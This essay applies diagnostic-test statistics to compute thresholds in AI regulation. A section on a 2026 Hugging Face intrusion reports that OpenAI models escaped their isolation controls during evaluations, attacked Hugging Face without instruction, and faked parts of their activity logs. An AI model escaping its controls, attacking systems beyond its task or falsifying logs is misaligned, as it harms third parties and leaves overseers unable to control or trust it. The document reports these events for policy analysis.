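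A trial's results also apply only to the kinds of users and the models it tested. People with laboratory training might get more or less out of a model than novices do, which is the spectrum effect applied to users instead of patients. Developers had also released newer models by the time Hong and colleagues published. Trials are therefore useful for checking whether capability tests predict real outcomes, but running one for every model above and below a compute threshold would be impractical.

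### Incidents and differential verification

An actual incident can show an ability that tests failed to bring out, and it involves no artificial setting. But the absence of known incidents is poor evidence that a model is harmless. A dangerous model causes harm only if somebody misuses it or it escapes, and the harm becomes a known incident only if someone notices it, traces it to that model and makes the result public. KQED points out that escapes from test environments may have happened even at developers that had disclosed none.

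If investigators rely on evaluations for flagged models and on incidents for unflagged ones, they are using a strict standard for one group and a lax one for the other. This is *differential verification*. Suppose that in the running example, tests identify 12 of the 15 dangerous models above the line, while only 1 of the 5 below it ever causes harm that anyone traces back to it:

| | Recorded as dangerous | Recorded as harmless | Total |
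|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Unflagged | 1 | 949 | 950 |

The apparent sensitivity is 12 out of 13, or 92%, compared with the true 75%. In general,

apparent sensitivity = TP × d / (TP × d + FN × h)

where TP and FN are the numbers of flagged and unflagged dangerous models, *d* is the share of the flagged ones that tests identify and *h* is the share of the unflagged ones that reveal themselves through harm. If *d* and *h* are equal, the estimate is correct even though both standards miss cases. Here *d* is 80% and *h* is 20%.

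This error is harder to spot than partial verification because the table has no gaps. The 949 unflagged models that have caused no known harm look as though somebody had cleared them. Begg and Greenes' formula doesn't correct this error, because it uses the share of recorded cases in each row, and with these figures it gives 92% again.

Following up people who test negative, as some investigators did for prostate cancer, works fairly well when an undetected disease eventually causes symptoms. Dangerous models have no such natural course, and one could sit unused on a download site for years without ever entering the records.

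Using incidents to judge both flagged and unflagged models would make the screen's sensitivity look too low. When an evaluation finds a flagged model dangerous, its developer may restrict access or add safeguards. Flagged models would then cause fewer incidents because the screen had worked, and a disproportionate share of the remaining incidents would come from unflagged models.

### Danger that appears after the test

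A model can become dangerous after an evaluation, just as some people in the Busselton study may have developed their cancer after the blood test. A developer may train the model further, or users may connect it to software that lets it do things it couldn't do before.

Small improvements at each step can greatly raise a model's chance of completing a task with many steps. Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance of completing an attack by multiplying the chances of completing each stage, given that the earlier ones succeeded. In the 32-step simulated network attack they discuss, a model that completes each step 95% of the time finishes the whole attack 19% of the time. If a new tool raises the rate per step to 98%, the model finishes 52% of the time. An evaluator could therefore correctly record that a model usually fails, and a few months later the same model could succeed more than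 half the time with a new tool.

Giving a model new tools can change whether it is dangerous, but it doesn't change the training compute, so the screen's result stays the same. Further training can change both the danger and the screen's result, because California counts the added compute towards the total. A model can therefore be unflagged when evaluators test it and flagged by the time it causes an incident. To put the model in one cell of the table, investigators have to pick a date and use the compute, tools and abilities it had then.

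### When the law's own label is the yardstick

Since evaluations are scarce and incidents unreliable, a researcher might use legal status instead, but legal status depends partly on training compute. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Checking a compute-based screen against that list would therefore mean judging the screen partly by its own results. Medical researchers call this *incorporation bias*. It occurs, for example, when doctors count a positive blood test among their reasons for diagnosing a disease and then use those diagnoses to judge the blood test.

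In the running example, suppose the developers of 2 of the 50 flagged models persuade the Commission that their models pose no systemic risk, and the other 48 keep the label. Suppose the Commission also designates 1 of the 950 unflagged models.

| | Against legal status | Against true danger |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98% (48 of 49) | 75% (15 of 20) |
| Specificity | 99.8% (949 of 951) | 96.4% (945 of 980) |
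| Positive predictive value | 96% (48 of 50) | 30% (15 of 50) |

A useless screen could produce equally good figures in the middle column. If the law presumed systemic risk in every model released on a Tuesday, and few developers contested the label, release on a Tuesday would have a sensitivity close to 100%. The middle column measures how seldom the Commission departs from the presumption. It would be more informative about danger if the Commission regularly decided cases on evidence about capabilities, including cases below the compute threshold.

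California's incident records will have a similar defect. Apart from voluntary reports, every incident in them will involve a model above the compute threshold, so a researcher who used them as the reference standard would calculate that the threshold has a sensitivity of 100%. Outsiders will struggle to check this because SB 53 exempts the individual reports from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on them, but only with anonymised and aggregated information, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

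### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-known incident of 2026 shows how little such records can contain. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. Days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were among those involved, while Bloomberg put the number at three, according to KQED.

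Public information comes mainly from the two companies and from investigators OpenAI let in. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September that both groups had agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how well the company's safeguards or response had worked. By then Reuters had connected OpenAI's agents to an earlier, undisclosed incident involving a German website.

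SB 53 did not require any of this to be reported to the state. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He was referring to the conditions for a reportable incident, not to the threshold of 10^26 operations.

KQED gives two reasons why the hack fell outside the law's reporting requirements. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, which the hack did not, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. According to Mission Local, the law also covers dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, even if no one is injured. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so without the exclusion for evaluations, OpenAI might have had to report the deception. The state evidently did not consider the incident reportable,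 though it is debatable whether deceiving a developer should be exempt because it happened during a test of hacking ability.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic offered another explanation in December 2026, saying that a California review had blamed the law's reliance on the compute line. He most likely meant the report that California's Government Operations Agency released on 18 November, after the governor asked a group of experts how to update the state's AI safety laws. The governor's announcement mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments. Its main recommendations are independent testing, wider incident reporting, emergency shutdown powers and limits on AI that designs its own successors. It does not single out the compute line as the reason the hack went unreported, though the baseline standards proposed for all AI companies would make the line less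 important.

The state's dedicated review of the compute definition is a separate document, due on 1 January 2027 according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. McCandlish's explanation would still fit a concern that California's governor raised in 2024, when he vetoed a previous AI safety bill. He objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

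KQED's explanation has much better support. A reportable incident must both involve a model above the compute line and meet one of the conditions on harm or deception. According to the state, the hack failed the second requirement, so lowering the line would not have made it reportable. OpenAI's request to extend the law to models in training or evaluation also supports this explanation. Constantin reports that the company also wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential data. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, likewise called on California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

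The compute threshold could have been a second obstacle if the models were below 10^26 FLOP. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local takes her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident. If she meant compute, her remark would support McCandlish's view of the law, but it would be hard to reconcile with Grok 3, which had exceeded 10^26 FLOP months before the law passed.

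The hack is strong evidence that the models could carry out a cyberattack without human direction. It is not yet evidence that California's screen caught or missed a dangerous model, because that depends on whether the models could cause harm on the scale the law describes and on their total training compute, which OpenAI has not published.

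## How far do published claims about compute thresholds survive both biases?

Correcting only spectrum bias or only verification bias can leave an estimate of sensitivity as wrong as before. In the invented population of 1,000 models, the compute screen misses 5 of the 20 dangerous ones, all outside the class of large general models. Evaluators will find them only if they examine models that are both unflagged and outside that class.

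### Correcting one bias at a time

The screen flags 47 of the 74 large general models, and none of the other 27 is dangerous. Of the remaining 926 models it flags 3, one of them dangerous. What evaluators conclude about sensitivity depends on which models they examine:

| What the evaluators do | Models examined | Dangerous models found | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine all flagged models | 50 | 15 flagged | 100% |
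| Also examine the unflagged large general models | 77 | 15 flagged, 0 unflagged | 100% |
| Examine all flagged models and report each class separately | 50 | 14 large and 1 other, all flagged | 100% in each class |
| Examine every model | 1,000 | 15 flagged, 5 unflagged | 75% |

Evaluators who add the 27 unflagged large models remove verification bias within that class, but their estimate doesn't change, and they could easily take this as proof that the screen misses nothing. Splitting the results by class doesn't help either if evaluators examine only flagged models, because the estimate for each class is then 100%, and so is any weighted average of them.

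Examining every large model does sometimes change the estimate. In the variant where 4 of the 14 dangerous large models are below the threshold, it gives a sensitivity of 71%, which is closer to the true 55% but still too high.

In the original example, the two biases push sensitivity and specificity in the same directions:

| Measure | Figures from large general models applied to all models | Only flagged models examined | Exceptions |
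|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (true value 75%) | Too high, 100% | Too high, 100% | A corrected estimate is too low if evaluators chose the most worrying unflagged models |
| Specificity (96.4%) | Too low, 45% | Too low, 0% | Nearly right if evaluators count every unflagged model as harmless and few are dangerous |
| Positive predictive value (30%) | About right, 30% | Right | Wrong if flagged models in the studied class are dangerous more or less often than elsewhere, or if evaluators examine only the most suspicious ones |
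| Negative predictive value (99.5%) | Slightly too high, 100% | Impossible to calculate | Too low if evaluators chose the most worrying unflagged models |

Medical studies that compare very sick patients with very healthy ones overstate specificity, whereas verification bias understates it, so the two errors can partly cancel. Both overstate sensitivity, however, so a plausible specificity estimate is not evidence that the sensitivity estimate is accurate.

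### Claims from 2024 and 2025

Heim and Koessler called compute thresholds "currently the best tool available for identifying potentially risky GPAI [general-purpose AI] models". *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls them "one of the best options available", a slightly weaker claim. Much of the argument for these claims concerns cost and timing, since a developer can calculate training compute before there is a model to evaluate. Neither bias affects that part of the argument.

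The remaining part is a comparison of accuracy, and it needs less data than one might expect. Suppose two screens, A and B, run on the same models, of which *D* are dangerous. If A catches TP_A of the dangerous models and B catches TP_B, then

sensitivity of A / sensitivity of B = (TP_A / D) / (TP_B / D) = TP_A / TP_B

The unknown *D* cancels when one screen's sensitivity is divided by another's. Suppose a screen based on the number of users also flags 50 of the 1,000 models, and 10 of those are dangerous. Compute catches 15, so it is 1.5 times as sensitive, whether the population contains 20 dangerous models or 200. Evaluators would only need to examine the models that at least one screen flags. The ratio would apply only to that mix of models, and it wouldn't show that compute catches most dangerous models. If there were 200, compute would catch 7.5% of them.

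Heim and Koessler argued from scaling laws and the practical defects of the alternatives, without a head-to-head comparison of this kind. Part of the problem was already visible in estimates they cited, which suggested that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A 20-fold gain would lift a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold, to the level of one trained with 10^26 FLOP and not improved afterwards.

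Reasoning models and distillation have since provided clear examples. Sam McCandlish's disclosure that some of Anthropic's 2026 models advanced the frontier while below 10^26 is a more direct problem. This evidence weakens the claim that compute sorts leading models well. It is still plausible that compute sorts them better than other early measures do, since the evidence doesn't show that any of those would do better. But that wouldn't mean that compute misses few dangerous models.

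Sara Hooker made the opposing case in 2024. According to Heim and Koessler, she questioned whether compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. They replied that her paper lacked nuance about what a threshold can and should do.

"Poor proxy" could mean that most flagged models are harmless, that the screen misses many dangerous models, or that compute and danger are only weakly correlated across all models. Testing the third claim would require measuring both compute and danger in a representative sample of models. The result would depend on the range of models sampled, because the correlation is much weaker among models near a legal threshold than among models spanning a decade. Hooker and her critics could therefore both be right about different populations of models.

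Her warning about obsolescence has held up, since developers have kept finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. But the examples critics cite most are also a biased sample. People write about an unflagged model such as DeepSeek-R1 or Evo 2 because its abilities are surprising, and hardly anyone writes about the hundreds of unremarkable ones. These examples show that a compute threshold can miss a capable model, but they can't be used to estimate how often it misses a dangerous one.

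Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (June 2025) described thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools to implement policy" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill. This description survives both biases because it is barely a claim about accuracy. A single misclassified model makes a threshold imperfect, and "necessary" here means that a law has to define whom it covers. To keep thresholds current, they also advised policymakers to be ready to replace the metric itself, not just the number. Doing that on evidence would require somebody to notice that compute was failing, which examining flagged models alone would not reveal.

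Heim and Koessler also suggested combining compute with other metrics, such as the number of users. The effect on accuracy depends on how a law combines them. If meeting either test is enough to cover a model, the rule catches at least as many dangerous models as compute alone but raises more false alarms. The EU's power to designate models below its compute line works this way. If a model must meet both tests, the rule raises fewer false alarms but catches no more dangerous models than compute alone. California uses a revenue test in this way to decide who has the heavier duties.

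### The dispute over 10^25

In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) also proposed a federal rule with both a compute and a financial criterion. It would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company acknowledged that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make sense, and asked that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year.

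In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said the bill represented the June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected on X the day after Politico's story. He said that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that the proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that well-funded labs could absorb the costs more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise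 Costs*, 2026).

His objection is about how many companies the rule would cover and, by implication, about positive predictive value, since he expects many of their models to be less capable than those the rules are meant to cover. Testing it doesn't require knowing how many dangerous models remain unflagged. Data on compute, revenue and research spending would show how many companies are covered, and evaluating a representative sample of the newly covered models would show how many are harmless.

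The objection doesn't fit the June text well on the number of companies. A start-up with $100 million in AI revenue and a $300 million research budget would be exempt however much compute it used. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes the number of companies that the proposed threshold captures as small. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had answered similar criticism in August by saying that the company tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage.

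Sacks's best argument is about what will happen "eventually." As computing gets cheaper, more companies will train models above 10^25 FLOP, and as AI spreads through the economy, more of them will earn $500 million from it, a threshold that Anthropic would adjust only for inflation. The compute threshold would then exclude few large companies, and the financial tests would account for most exclusions.

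The comparison with 10^27 is weaker support for a higher threshold. A threshold of 10^26 misses the frontier-advancing Claude models that McCandlish described within days, while one of 10^25 may catch them. His statement is the best public evidence for preferring 10^25 to 10^26, although his company has a stake in the dispute and the statement concerns general capability rather than danger.

Advocates of stricter regulation criticized the draft for a different reason. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and could make it legally harder than it is today to prevent the release of a dangerous model. Moving the compute threshold would not address this objection, because it concerns what the government may do after someone has found a dangerous model.

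### How many models does each line flag?

The most detailed forecast comes from Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected the total compute that the world would spend on AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year, and set aside 30–40% of it for training models that developers would release. They then divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute had gone to models within a factor of ten of the largest. Their forecasts for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals, were:

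| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Their method gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI counted 24. The match is less impressive because they had fixed the size of that year's largest model at its real value. Their intervals also contained every count from 2020 to 2023, but the method's parameters came from those same years.

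The count from April 2025 is a slightly better test. Epoch AI then knew of 30 models above 10^25, and Kumar and Manning put the number above 10^26 at 2. The 10^25 count had risen from 24 to 30 in three and a half months. At that pace, it would reach about 45 by December, which was their median forecast.

The evidence for 2026 is thinner because developers of leading models mostly keep their training compute private. In April, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably cross the EU's threshold within months, which is compatible with the forecast's median increase of 32 over the year. The number of models above 10^26 may be growing more slowly than expected if most of one leading company's models were still below that threshold, but one company is limited evidence. Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 is within Kumar and Manning's interval whether it refers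 to the start or the end of that year.

These are counts of models, and the number with legal duties may be lower or higher. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU would not regulate a model available only in China, and that image and video generators may not count as general-purpose. But the rules could also apply to companies that modify someone else's model, so a small firm could come under a compute-based rule without having paid for a large training run. That is a more realistic worry for start-ups than training a large model themselves. The financial tests in Anthropic's June proposal would still exempt most start-ups.

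Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which requires something like a thousand citations, a million monthly users or a training cost above $1 million. Nearly every model close to the frontier qualifies, but many smaller ones don't. Researchers therefore know roughly how many models are above each compute threshold and far less about how many are below it. The invented example had exactly 950 unflagged models, but nobody has a reliable count of unflagged models in the real population.

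A threshold that moves with the frontier would keep the workload steady. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a threshold covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest so far would capture 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. The largest models are at 10^27 FLOP, according to Sacks, which would put that threshold at 10^26 now. It would suit a regulator who wants to watch the frontier, but its sensitivity for a fixed danger, such as the ability to help a novice make a particular weapon, would tend to fall each time the threshold rose.

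### What a lower line would cost and what it would catch

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would flag about 53 more models by the end of 2026, based on the difference between the two median forecasts. If examining each model cost $2 million, an invented figure, the total would be about $106 million. A regulator could make this estimate without evaluating any of the 53, using only their number and the typical cost of examining models already flagged. The estimate would be rough, because smaller models may be cheaper to examine and some of the 53 are no longer in use.

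Estimating how many of the 53 are dangerous is harder, because a regulator with a line at 10^26 has left them unflagged and mostly unexamined. In the running example, suppose a lower line would flag 50 more models. The evaluators know that their workload would double, but they cannot tell from the original 50 models how many more dangerous ones they would catch. If they assumed that 30% of the new models were dangerous, as above the old line, they would expect to catch 15 more, but only 5 dangerous models are left in the population. The lower line might catch all 5, raising sensitivity to 100%, or none of them, leaving it at 75%.

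Doctors had the same problem with the PSA test. They could measure how many more cancers a lower cut-off would detect only after a trial took biopsies from men with low readings.

European evaluations might help settle the American dispute. The EU already presumes systemic risk above 10^25, so developers should be evaluating many of the models between the two thresholds for the European market. If they or the Commission published comparable results, Congress could see how many more dangerous models a lower threshold would catch, though dangerous models below 10^25 would remain uncounted.

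### Is a filter worth having if nobody knows what it misses?

It can be, because a missed dangerous model may do far more harm than an unnecessary evaluation. Let *c* be the cost of examining a flagged model, and *B* the expected harm that examining a dangerous one prevents. Using the screen is better than examining nothing if

positive predictive value × B > c

This condition does not depend on sensitivity. In the running example, 50 examinations at $2 million each cost $100 million and find 15 dangerous models. That is worthwhile if each discovery prevents more than $6.7 million of expected harm. The state laws address disasters costing over $1 billion, so each discovery would only need to make one such disaster 0.7 percentage points less likely.

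The same reasoning applies to lowering the threshold, except that the relevant share is that of dangerous models among those newly flagged. One dangerous model among the 53 would justify examining them all if *B* is $200 million, but it would take six if *B* is $20 million. Anthropic and Sacks could agree on every fact about the models and still disagree about the threshold, because they assign different values to *B* and *c*.

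Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from autumn 2024, goes further and defends the filter against testing every model. It argues that universal testing might catch some dangerous models that the filter misses, but only through thousands of pointless evaluations, which would hurt start-ups most. This comparison does depend on the filter's sensitivity. Examining the other 950 models in the example would cost $1.9 billion. If 5 of them are dangerous, that is $380 million for each one found, which may well be too much, but if 45 are, it is $42 million.

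The essay argued that a compute threshold would miss few dangerous models because frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear there first. That was reasonable in 2024, but McCandlish's disclosure has made it doubtful. Transformer also proposed raising the threshold whenever models at a new level of compute turned out to be harmless. This would miss no dangerous models at the time, but a year later a developer with better methods could train one with that same amount of compute, and nobody would be required to examine it.

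Even the modest defence that a filter beats doing nothing depends on assumptions about what happens after a model is flagged. If a flag leads only to a short transparency report, as it can in California, *B* may be close to zero. Leading companies also test their flagship models voluntarily, so a law's benefit is only the harm prevented by the scrutiny it adds.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on the duties it triggers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to include audits and evaluators embedded in companies, which would cost far more per model than a letter to the European Commission. Sacks would also count the useful, harmless models that small companies might decide not to build, a loss that no evaluation budget includes.

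The defence also assumes that the line does not make anyone less careful about unflagged models. California's governor worried about this when he vetoed the 2024 bill. If officials and customers treat models below the line as cleared, they may overlook dangerous ones they would otherwise have caught. In the running example, this could cancel at most 5 of the 15 discoveries, because only 5 dangerous models are unflagged. If 45 were unflagged, more discoveries could be lost than gained.

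## How could the accuracy of a compute screen be measured?

A study can avoid both biases by evaluating a random sample of unflagged models along with the flagged ones. Epidemiologists call this a two-phase design, because every case gets the cheap test and only some get the expensive one. For a compute screen, the hard parts are listing every model, finding out how much compute each one used, and paying for the second phase.

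### The two-phase design

Investigators would take four steps:

1. List every model in the population that the claim is about, as of a fixed date.
2. Record each model's training compute and its class, such as large general, distilled or biological.
3. Evaluate all flagged models and a random sample of unflagged ones, with the same tests, the same effort and the same definition of danger.
4. Weight each result by the inverse of the model's chance of selection, and fill in the two-by-two table with the weighted counts.

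In the running example, the investigators examine every flagged model, so each counts once. If they also examine a random 100 of the 950 unflagged models, each unflagged model has a 100/950 chance of being chosen, so each one examined counts 9.5 times. If one of the 100 is dangerous, the screen missed an estimated 9.5 dangerous models, and its estimated sensitivity is 15 / (15 + 9.5), or 61%. Because the investigators choose the unflagged models at random, the assumption behind the Begg and Greenes correction holds by design.

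The weights can change the estimate a great deal. *Adjusting for Partial Verification or Workup Bias in Meta-Analyses* (de Groot, Dendukuri and colleagues, 2012) collects studies of a test that looks for an aggressive type of breast cancer and scores each tumour from 0 to 3+. One study deliberately concentrated on patients with the ambiguous score of 2+, who made up 315 of its 360 patients (88%), compared with about 11% of patients in general. Of the 96 patients with the aggressive type, 32 scored 3+, so a cut-off at 3+ seems to have a sensitivity of 33%. Weighting each score by its usual share of patients raises that to 84%.

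Even the 84% sensitivity estimate is uncertain, because the study examined only 10 patients with the lowest scores and found no aggressive cancer among them. About 77% of all patients have such scores, and the rate of aggressive cancer among them was 3% in the pooled studies. Using that rate lowers the estimate to 72%. Unflagged AI models are also a large group with few cases.

Investigators also need to know how many unflagged models there are. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, point out that sampling test-positives and test-negatives separately gives predictive values, but gives sensitivity only if the investigators know what share of the population got each result.

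If a study compares known dangerous models with harmless ones, the screen's positive predictive value depends on how many of each the investigators chose. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of this kind on spinal abscesses, with 63 patients who had an abscess and 126 who had only back pain, a ratio of two comparison patients per case. Three classic symptoms occurred together in 5 of the first group and 1 of the second, and the study reported a positive predictive value of 5/6, or 83%. If 1% of patients with back pain had an abscess, the value would be about 9%.

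### How many unflagged models?

Five of the 950 unflagged models in the example are dangerous. The chance that a random 100 includes none of them is

850/950 × 849/949 × 848/948 × 847/947 × 846/946 = 57%

so the investigators would find at least one 43% of the time. With a random 300, they would do so 85% of the time.

A sample of 100 would also give a very rough estimate. The estimated sensitivity would be 100% if investigators found no dangerous models in the sample, 61% if they found one and 44% if they found two. No possible result would give the true value of 75%. The estimated number of missed models would be right on average over many studies, but investigators would probably run only one.

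Finding no dangerous models in a sample of unflagged ones still limits how common they are likely to be. If a share *p* of unflagged models were dangerous, a sample of *n* would contain none with a probability of about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when *np* is 3. By the resulting "rule of three", statisticians who find no cases among *n* can be 95% confident that the true share is below 3/*n*.

| Unflagged models examined, none dangerous | Upper limit on the share that are dangerous | Lower limit on sensitivity | Lower limit after finite-population correction |
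|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 34% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 61% | 68% |

The last column accounts for the sample being a sizeable part of the population. The rule of three assumes an unlimited number of unflagged models, but once 300 of 950 have been examined, only 650 remain unexamined. For ordinary estimates, the finite-population correction multiplies the margin of error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where *N* is the population size and *n* is the sample size. With *N* = 950, this factor is 0.95 for a sample of 100 and 0.83 for a sample of 300. The figures in the table come from the exact probabilities.

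Showing that a screen misses few dangerous models requires examining far more models. To be 95% confident that sensitivity is at least 90%, the investigators would have to examine 738 of the 950 unflagged models and find none dangerous. All these limits assume that the evaluations detect every dangerous model examined.

### Sampling each class separately

A simple random sample of 100 would include about three of the 27 unflagged large general models, and about one such sample in twenty would include none. Drawing a separate sample from each class prevents this. It also gives a sensitivity for each class, which investigators can reweight when the mix of models changes.

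Separate samples let investigators look harder where they expect to find missed models. Suppose 100 of the unflagged models are of kinds that worry them, such as distilled reasoning models, and that 4 of the 5 dangerous ones are among these:

| Unflagged models | Number | Dangerous | Examined | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large general | 27 | 0 | 10 | 2.7 |
| Suspect kinds | 100 | 4 | 60 | 1.7 |
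| All others | 823 | 1 | 30 | 27.4 |

This design also uses 100 evaluations, but it has a 98% chance of finding at least one dangerous model, compared with 43% for a simple random sample. The most likely results are two or three dangerous models among the suspect kinds and none elsewhere, which would give a sensitivity of 82% or 75%, respectively.

Sampling suspects heavily gives a much weaker guarantee about how many dangerous models were missed. Finding none among 30 of the 823 ordinary models is still compatible with about 80 dangerous ones, in which case the screen's sensitivity would be around 15%. If the investigators had suspected the wrong kinds of model and all five dangerous ones were among the 823, they would have only a 17% chance of finding any. Heavy sampling of suspects is better for finding missed models, while an even spread is better for limiting how many there could be.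 A study meant to support a claim about sensitivity therefore needs to evaluate a good number of ordinary models.

### Listing and counting the models

Investigators would have to build the list of models themselves. They could merge Epoch AI's database of notable models with the catalogues of download sites and developers, and use the overlap to estimate how many models are missing. If one list has 600 models, another has 500 and 400 are on both, the estimated total is 600 × 500 / 400, or 750. The two lists contain 700 different models, so about 50 would be missing. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a model more likely to be on the other. Well-known models tend to be on both, so the true total is probably higher. Models that companies use only internally may be on neither.

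Excluding models trained with less than some minimum amount of compute, such as 10^22 FLOP, would keep the list manageable. The measured sensitivity would then apply only to models above that minimum.

Many entries on any list would be variants of one another. Developers and hobbyists fine-tune the same base model again and again, and if one version can write working malware, its siblings often can too. Ten such variants are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Survey statisticians divide the sample size by a *design effect*,

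1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of variants examined per family and *ρ* is how strongly their results agree, from 0 to 1. With ten variants per family and a *ρ* of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. A sample of 300 is then worth about 55 independent models, and finding none dangerous puts the lower limit on sensitivity at 22% instead of 61%.

The remedy is to sample model families at random first, and then one or two variants from each. Some models have several parents, though, which makes the family tree hard to work out.

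Sensitivity also depends on whether variants are counted. If one of the five missed models had 40 dangerous descendants, all unflagged, sensitivity would be 75% counting only the original models and 25% counting every version. A regulator might want both figures, because the first measures how well the screen spots new dangerous models and the second accounts for how many are in circulation.

### Missing compute figures and small numbers

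Where developers don't disclose training compute, outsiders can often estimate it well enough to tell which side of the line a model is on, provided it isn't close. For models that are close, investigators should calculate sensitivity twice, counting them first as above the line and then as below it. If 2 of the 15 flagged dangerous models had estimates just above the line, sensitivity would be between 65% and 75%. With many such models, the range would be too wide to be useful, and only figures from the developers would narrow it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose giving auditors confidential access to records of training and compute allocation, which would solve the problem at the companies that agreed.

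There are also few models near the frontier. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts estimated in late 2025 that only a few models exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 24. Evaluating all 24 would leave no sampling error in the positive predictive value for those models. But if 6 were dangerous, the underlying risk could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 47%, so the result would be a poor guide to next year's models. Pooling several years would give a larger sample but mix in older models that were built differently. Investigators could also use data from models just below the threshold by estimating how the probability that a model is dangerous rises with compute across all models, but they would have to assume a shape for the curve.

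### Cost and access

At the invented price of $2 million per evaluation, evaluating 300 unflagged models would cost $600 million. Cheap automated tests could reduce that cost. Suppose the investigators ran one on all 950 for $10,000 each, or $9.5 million in total, and it picked out 50 models, including 4 of the 5 dangerous ones. Full evaluations of those 50 would cost another $100 million.

The cheap test is itself a screen, however, so the investigators would have to check some of the 900 models it cleared. A random sample of 100 would have an 11% chance of including the one remaining dangerous model, and even if the sample contained none, there could plausibly be about 25 among the 900. Cheap tests greatly reduce the cost of finding dangerous models, but they do little to reduce the number of random checks needed to rule them out.

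Investigators could also follow every model in the study for a year or two and record any incidents. This requires few resources and may reveal dangers that the evaluations missed, but incidents are too unreliable a standard to replace the evaluations.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train away its refusals, while outsiders usually reach a closed model through an interface with the safeguards on. If most flagged models are closed and most unflagged ones are open, this difference alone would mean that the two groups are tested to different standards. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits. The first matches the best current practice, and the top two, at which auditors rely least on what the company tells them, are not yet feasible.

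Some developers would refuse to take part. If the investigators drew 100 unflagged models, found no danger in the 80 they evaluated and could not get access to the other 20, the worst case would be that all 20 are dangerous. Across the whole population, the screen would then have missed 190 dangerous models, and its sensitivity would be 7%. That figure is implausibly low, but a study should still report the refusals because developers with something to hide may be more likely to refuse.

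### What an accuracy claim should state

Medical researchers have standard checklists for studies like this, such as STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy), which lists what investigators should report. The current version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), has 30 items, including a diagram of how participants moved through the study. A checklist has limited effect by itself; after the first version appeared in 2003, studies reported only 1.4 more items on average.

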